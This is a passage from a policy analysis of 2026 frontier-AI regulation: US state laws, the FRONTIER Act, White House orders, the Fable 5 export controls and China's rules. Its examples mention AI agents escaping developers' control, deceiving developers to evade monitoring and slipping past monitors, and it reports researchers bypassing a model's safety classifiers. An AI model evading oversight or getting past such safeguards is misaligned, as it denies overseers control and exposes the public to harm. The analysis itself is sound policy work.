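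Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, whereas California only requires a developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators. The auditors will check whether the developer has kept its published promises. This addresses the obvious weak point in a law built on such promises, which is that the developer may not keep them.

### One incident in three states

A hypothetical developer has a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model and $600 million in revenue. In March 2027, an AI agent that its engineers use internally escapes their control and disrupts a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured.

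| When | State | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | California | If lives are still in danger, a warning to the police or a public-safety agency |
| Within 72 hours | New York | A report to the office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Within 15 days | California | A report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| At the next quarterly date | California | A summary of its assessments of risk from internal use |
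| From 2028 | Illinois | A yearly independent audit |

None of this is onerous, because a competent safety team would write one report for the earliest deadline and send it to everybody. The $1 million fine for ignoring California's deadline is also small for such a company, at about 0.17% of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be about $18 million.

If nobody were hurt, the developer might not have to report the incident to California. SB 53 counts the theft of weights, or a loss of control, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent just stole the hospital's records, the developer would have to report it only in special circumstances, for example if the agent had deceived the developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is a serious gap because runaway agents are, at least for now,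 more likely to damage computer systems than to injure people.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released on 4 June 2026. The draft also dealt with jobs, schools and research. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. They introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July.

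The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold and creates three tiers of developer. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model it deploys. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the government. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verifier to continuously assess its safety.

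The developer in the example would be "large" if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years, which is likely for a company training at that scale. It could not be "very large", because even three years at $600 million a year would bring in only $1.8 billion.

Both conditions must hold in each tier, which leaves a gap. A laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors to build superintelligence and sold nothing in the meantime would have no revenue, so it would fall in the lowest tier. It would not have to produce a framework, undergo an audit or file quarterly reports on internal use. It would have to report incidents and could receive an emergency order, but the government would have little regular information to base that order on. California's revenue threshold leaves the same gap.

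The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who may raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Yet the official must consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a dangerous model that falls below the EU threshold.

The bill's incident rules are stricter than SB 53's. A developer must report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, and must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of weights and loss of control count as incidents even if nobody is hurt, so the hospital case would be reportable whether or not anyone was harmed. Penalties reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a report that was a month late could cost the developer $30 million.

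*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the bill, notes that the June draft had strong whistleblower protections and the July bill has none. Employees may report incidents through the confidential channel, but the bill doesn't stop their employer from firing them for it.

#### What a verifier would check

The audit for large developers checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the assessment for very large ones covers the much harder question of whether the framework is good enough. The verifier has access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and reports to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to say what it will do about any weaknesses, and the verifier has a week to judge whether that response is adequate. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of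 Commerce within 72 hours.

In METR's review of Anthropic, no public authority could overrule the company's redactions. The FRONTIER Act would still let a company redact the public version of a report for trade secrets or security, but the Under Secretary could read the whole report and decide whether a redaction was justified.

"Good enough" has a definition. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. The bill gives no method for the comparison. On the most natural reading the verifier compares expected values:

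anticipated benefit > probability of catastrophe × damage

Suppose a verifier puts the chance of a $500 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000. The expected damage is $500 million, so a model with $2 billion in benefits would pass. It would still pass at 1 in 300, where the expected damage is about $1.7 billion. A very profitable model could therefore pass while carrying a risk that few people would accept in an aircraft. The benefits also go largely to the developer and its customers, but the people harmed might be neither. And no one has a reliable way to estimate the probability.

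#### The emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". SB 53 gives Californian officials no comparable power.

In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without warning. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue a second one on the same facts. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

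Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could be imprisoned for up to ten years. An order also applies to fine-tuned versions of the model and to any later model trained substantially on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. The provision on outputs covers distillation, which the EU's compute count misses.

The bill's key term, "imminent catastrophic risk", is poorly drafted. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, "present" includes any such risk that exists today, even if the harm is years away. A developer's lawyers would argue that "imminent" must add a further requirement. Judges would probably find that persuasive, but the literal text would support a Secretary who wanted a broad power.

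The greater worry is that the Secretary might not want to act. The order would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on this ground. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but it would also leave one political appointee with the sole federal power to restrict a model to stop an imminent disaster, and the bill contains no way to compel that person to decide.

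Only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. could review an order, and it could suspend a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. That seems reasonable for an emergency power that expires in weeks. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, also wanted a provision on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

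### Private regulators and liability

Licensed verifiers are private organisations that do a job a government agency does for drugs and aircraft. California's legislators have considered similar schemes. AB 1405, as introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol in a public register and let people report an auditor's misconduct. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify the safety of AI models. The bill's original version also gave developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over harm the models caused.

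Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, made a detailed case for such a bargain in 2025. Under his proposal, a government body licenses private regulators, each of which sets safety standards and checks whether developers meet them. Developers that choose to join are protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when a customer misuses their models. If a criminal used a certified model to run a fraud, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. A private regulator that became lax could lose its licence.

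Ball argues that private regulators would avoid the weaknesses of courts and government agencies. Courts take years, and judges and juries would have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a technology that changes every few months. A government agency struggles to hire experts and may become a political weapon. Private regulators could pay market salaries and revise their standards quickly, and developers would have a reason to join even without a mandate.

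The main problem is that the liability protection that attracts developers would be the same from every regulator, so they would prefer the one that demanded the least of them, and regulators would compete for their fees. Credit-rating agencies faced this incentive before 2008, when the banks that issued mortgage bonds paid for the ratings. The power to revoke a regulator's licence helps only if officials notice falling standards before a disaster happens. If a criminal used a certified model to cause a disaster, the victims could be left with a claim only against the criminal, who may have no money to compensate them.

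Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, raises a broader objection in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves, and cites the record of third-party checks in finance and aviation. A paper she co-wrote warns that companies may capture their auditors, that auditing rules may protect incumbents, and that a focus on catastrophe can miss harm to civil rights.

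Unlike Ball's bargain, the FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to use a verifier and protects the verifier, not the developers, from lawsuits. After a catastrophe caused by a model the verifier had assessed, people could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

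Verifiers have this immunity because few firms would assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the immunity also removes the usual penalty for careless work, leaving the Under Secretary's power to revoke licences as almost the only deterrent. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it assessed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

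A verifier must also lose its licence if technical change makes its methods obsolete. This is sensible while other verifiers have better methods. But if models became so capable that nobody could assess them, every verifier would have to lose its licence, while developers would still be legally required to hire one. The bill doesn't say whether developers would then have to stop work. The Secretary could issue an emergency order, but would need a finding about risks that nobody could measure.

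### From a freeze on state law to a floor

Attempts to preempt state AI laws, or displace them with federal law, began before the FRONTIER Act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, in a defence bill, also failed.

President Trump then acted against state AI laws without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force whose sole purpose is to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that a president cannot cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC made the same objection in July, when the Federal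 Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules.

EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a statute, but pressure can still lead states to weaken or abandon AI legislation. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican bill on frontier developers failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

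The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that this would turn a minimum standard for state law into a "federal ceiling" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the preemption.

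The July bill replaced the proposed temporary freeze with a narrower, permanent clause. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for users of AI, protections for children and rules for government purchases.

It won over some critics. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Knowledge, a consumer group, among those that objected to the draft's preemption. The group supports the July bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

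The word "new" in the clause might suggest that existing state laws survive, but Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The timing is a bigger problem, because the clause has no starting date of its own and would apply as soon as the bill became law, whereas large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. If the President signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules that day, and the federal ones would not begin until 1 March 2028. AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, supports the bill but asked Congress, in a statement on Capitol Releases, to keep state laws until the federal replacements are ready.

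On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more than it does. She has not yet published the full text.

For the $600 million developer, the July text would replace all the deadlines in the table above with federal ones. Under a floor, the federal 72 hours would replace California's 15 days, because 15 days is the weaker rule. The Illinois audit would probably still apply if the developer had spent too little on AI to need a federal one. SB 53 as a whole is harder to judge, because its deadline is weaker than the July bill's but it protects whistleblowers and that bill does not. The outcome depends on whether judges compare whole laws or single provisions, which Trahan's summary leaves to the full text or the courts.

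### One national standard or many state laws

In a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, argued that companies operate across the whole country, while states define AI products differently and sometimes impose conflicting rules. He said smaller businesses bear the heaviest costs and may withdraw from some states. In his view, preemption matters only as a means to a harmonised national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

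CCIA estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. The argument from a patchwork of state laws is weakest for frontier developer laws, because California, New York and Illinois regulate a few very rich companies in similar ways, and small firms have no duties under these laws unless they train frontier models.

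A better argument for federal law is the White House's view that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for national security, as reported in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A federal department can draw on classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers. It can also order a developer to stop everywhere in the country, which no state can do. This supports a strong federal role in catastrophic risk, but it doesn't by itself show that states must stop asking for reports.

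The main argument for state law is that states have acted while Congress hasn't. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, accepted in the same debate that catastrophic risks across state lines are a federal matter. But he wanted states to keep their powers over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and he attacked the three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The freeze had been in the June draft but was no longer in the bill. His objection applies even more strongly to a permanent clause.

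Alan Butler of EPIC said that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Under ordinary legal doctrine, federal law already prevails when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. If a Secretary of Commerce chose not to enforce the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could still sue for penalties under the July bill, but states could not add a rule that Congress had forgotten.

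On balance, the floor seems better for frontier safety, provided that Congress specifies how to compare the laws. It costs companies little as long as state laws stay this similar, and it lets states correct mistakes such as the missing whistleblower protections. If twenty states wrote incompatible audit rules, industry's argument would be much stronger.

### After the midterm elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. The 3 November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Besides the floor, the new version would require more incident reports and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

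The July bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so Trahan will have to introduce her version in the new one. It will compete with bills whose proposals range from a mandatory shutdown capability to a ban on superintelligence. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will be a member of the new House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

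Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, enough to pass the bill there without Republicans. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto a bill that left stricter state laws standing, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Trahan therefore needs Republican votes, and losing Obernolte would make them harder to get.

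## What the White House did about frontier models in 2026 without a statute

Congress passed no law on frontier models in 2026, so the President and his officials made the federal decisions about them. They used orders to federal agencies, promises from companies and an export-control law written for other goods. Meanwhile, the White House was challenging state AI laws through Executive Order 14365.

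| Measure | Object | Authority | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Models with advanced hacking abilities | National Security Agency | Voluntary testing before release |
| Export controls of 12–30 June | Foreigners' access to two Anthropic models | Commerce Department | Licence requirement |
| White House Accord of 29 September | Developers' safety controls | The companies | Internal checks and outside audits |
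| Super Intelligence Force, from 4 October | Federal AI policy | Officials who report to the President | A report with recommendations |

### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

The year's events began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced that it had chosen not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it could help hackers. It offered the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase (Anthropic, 2026). They could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything as good. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that it first needed safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs".

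No law required this restraint, but officials soon wanted a say in who got the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House on 17 April, while the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Later that month the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 70 companies, citing security and computing power. The two sides were already in a dispute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

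By then, officials were drafting an executive action and taking companies through possible guidance in "table reads", Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the signing after technology leaders had assembled for the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). He said he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that David Sacks, his former chief AI adviser, and other industry figures had reportedly phoned him. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

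### Voluntary testing before release

The White House's 2026 Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic espionage and code-breaking agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

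The agencies also had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer in the framework can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The order's text puts the 30 days before release to these partners, although many summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, describe them as a period before public release. A developer who followed the text closely would therefore give the model to the government first, then to organisations such as banks and utilities that need time to patch their systems, and then to the public.

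The NSA can move its threshold as models improve, which is easier than amending a compute figure in a statute. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass, but it stops outsiders from checking whether the tests are any good. The order's biggest limitation is that it covers only models that are good at hacking. It would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

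The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, already tests for a wider set of dangers. It has voluntary agreements with the major developers to examine models before release for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Its testing began under President Biden and followed the example of Europe's AI safety institutes. The order doesn't name CAISI, but lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected its experts to play a part because so much of the government's technical knowledge is there.

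The order attaches no consequence to a bad test result. If the tests showed that a model could take over the controls of a power station, officials could tell the developer, but the developer could still release the model. Nothing in the testing section may be read as authorising a mandatory licence or pre-approval. The White House denied that it was overseeing models at all, in a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, because doing so "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced a model off the market by means other than the order.

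### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety against attackers who partly evade them. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test these safeguards before the launch.

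Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way round them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the sender.

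The letter barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off every customer.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix Fable or withdraw it, that the company had refused, and that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company later reported that every other model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that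 result, but it named the models, three of which came from other companies, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides, usually by public rule, which sensitive goods and technologies need an export licence. It can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, as it had earlier done to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

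Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal bases in it: a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, and a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation fits the letter badly, because the letter also required licences for people with no link to those countries or uses, such as a schoolteacher in Toronto. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) finds some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported capabilities, but calls a worldwide requirement for every foreign person, regardless of purpose, unprecedented.

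A more basic problem is that chatting with Fable may not involve an export. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Fable's users get answers to their prompts but don't see the model's weights or code. In 2016, BIS explained that potential access alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Its regulations also exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this rule, although a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

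The government's best reply is that a rival could distill Fable by training its own model on a huge number of Fable's answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this as equivalent to reverse-engineering object code. It argues that object code doesn't count as a release just because someone could laboriously copy from it, and that the same should hold for a chatbot. The analogy seems a little too generous to Anthropic, which has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' capabilities this way. Even so, the risk of distillation would support limits on bulk use much better than a ban on a single question from abroad.

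Rozenshtein sets out another theory, under which a model's answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, for example, attack software. That theory would cover only dangerous answers, but the letter named the two models without distinguishing between dangerous and harmless answers. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover it. He still considers the government's position plausible on its face.

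Legal questions aside, it was odd to restrict access by nationality. The letter's terms covered a Canadian engineer hired to protect a waterworks but not an American who wanted to attack one. The letter stopped both only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. It also shut out foreign staff at Anthropic who might have helped repair the flaw.

### Who decided, and how the controls ended

The letter came from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed it and that none needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call,"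 he said. When members asked who had analysed the risk, he pointed to CAISI.

That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which says that CAISI tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have used weaker words. But if its testers thought well of the original safeguards, the case for an emergency order must have rested on something else.

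The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in a letter described by Fortune (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses ordinary programming requests more often.

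Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Lutnick's letter linked the end of the restrictions to commitments by the company. The June order had only invited developers to share their models, but Anthropic agreed to that and more while its best product was off the market.

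The two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. With a shared scale, Lutnick could have cited a score and Anthropic could have contested it, though the scale would restrain the same companies that are writing it.

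### The White House Accord

By September the debate had shifted from misuse by hackers to the AI agents that had escaped over the summer. The White House responded with a one-page set of promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

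Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

- Staff monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent them from getting into computer systems where they have no business.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets faults fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor, and sees that the company acts on them.

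This is a sensible design for a company that wants to hear bad news. The internal team reports to someone other than the managers who want to launch the product, and the auditor gives the directors a second opinion. The design covers training as well as release, so it could catch the kind of incident that prompted it.

The Accord creates no legal duty, and Trump called it "morally binding", as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports. Nobody outside a signatory company has any part in enforcing it, and the companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common test method, though the signatories will meet regularly to work on standards.

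Suppose an auditor found in March 2027 that a company's monitoring missed one in five attempts by its agents to leave a test environment. The auditor would tell the board committee. If the committee decided to launch anyway, the Accord would give no public official the right to be told. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, report to the AI Office. The closest thing to a federal sanction in the US is general consumer law, under which the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception. The Accord's signatories accept that Congress could later write the four layers into law, and a statute would then need to add little more than a regulator and a penalty.

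On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law permits, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Agencies may now use the word for ordinary software, such as a program that sorts tax forms, so a law on superintelligence in the usual sense will have to make clear that it uses the word differently.

### The Super Intelligence Force

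Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is a group of officials who also hold other jobs, unlike the Space Force, the military branch he had said he would model it on, which Congress created by statute. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. He is a Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, among its leaders. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

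The Force coordinates federal policy and is to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. Its charter also calls for a review of how the government learns about AI-related breaches, and for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Because of that restriction, the review can improve incident reporting but can't give the government the power it lacks to stop a dangerous model on stated grounds.

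### The case for acting without a statute

The administration's main argument against regulation is about China. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance and Trump prefer working with AI companies to regulating them, and Trump maintains that a slowdown could hand Chinese companies the lead. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". American rules would do little to protect Americans from a dangerous system that someone else built first. This is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a short compulsory test, since the administration treated 30 days of government access as an acceptable delay in its June order.

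Clayton also argues that existing law can deal with the harms. He cited consumer protection, product liability and the Justice Department in an interview that Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarises. The June order accordingly tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This works well against a criminal who uses a chatbot, but less well when an agent breaks in without instructions, because hacking laws generally require that a person intended the break-in. Companies become liable only after the damage is done, and none could pay for a catastrophe.

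In the same interview Clayton compared AI to aviation, where the government promoted both the industry and safety. The comparison is good but favours his critics, because an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, from a regulator that acts under a statute with published standards.

The best point in the administration's favour is speed. Commerce acted three days after Fable's release and changed its mind within three weeks, while the EU's AI Office had still reached no formal decision by December. That speed would have mattered a great deal if Amazon's researchers had found something catastrophic.

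That speed came with few checks on Lutnick's power. He needed no published standard, hearing or second signature, and the only outside check was a lawsuit. One challenge began on 23 June, but he withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left a judge with little to decide. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would at least come with a hearing and an expiry date.

Without a standard, it is also impossible to rule out favouritism. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic, which he had already banned from the Pentagon. This doesn't prove that the motive was political, since officials may have believed Amazon's report. But if they didn't believe it, a company in Anthropic's position has no rule to cite against the order.

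Critics who agree on little else dislike this arrangement. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every AI company whenever someone finds a flaw. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that a licensing regime has arrived, but not one anyone wanted. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Two days before the letter, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

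Kessler's testimony supports the view that testing is now voluntary mainly in name. He told the committee that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. The order's promise of no licensing doesn't prevent BIS from using those tools, because it limits only what officials may do under that section and doesn't change export law. Developers may well cooperate for this reason, but they don't know what test result would lead BIS to act. Foreign customers have also learned that they can suddenly lose access to an American model, which works against the administration's goal of having the world build on American AI.

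This president or a later one could drop all of it. A Biden-era rule that put model weights on the control list would in theory have given export control a better legal footing, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025. The June order, the Force and the Accord are no better protected than that rule was.

Export controls have another weakness that more capable systems would expose. They restrict who may use a model, so Anthropic's American employees could have kept using Fable and Mythos throughout those 18 days, including to build successor models. Anthropic turned off its customers' access within hours, which is somewhat reassuring, but the model itself still existed and worked.

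## China's filing and security-review rules for AI services

American officials restricted Claude Fable 5 only after its release. In China, a company must go to the regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. That regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also censors the internet. Its rules mainly govern the service people use, and the model behind it matters mostly because it produces the service's answers.

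China had no national law specifically on AI in November, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes. The CAC and several ministries have instead issued a series of "measures" under older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The legal scholar Chen Zihan writes in Legal Daily's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) that early rules dealt with data, algorithms and networks, later ones with content, and the newest with relationships between people and machines.

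### What a company must do before it launches a chatbot

A hypothetical start-up in Chengdu that wants to sell a chatbot built on its own language model must first work out whether the main rules apply. These are the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (available in English from AGORA), which cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They don't cover a tool for the start-up's own staff. It is unclear whether they cover sales to other businesses, because they don't define "the public". According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), some lawyers think a closed service for named clients is exempt, while others think the measures cover a standard product sold to any business that wants it.

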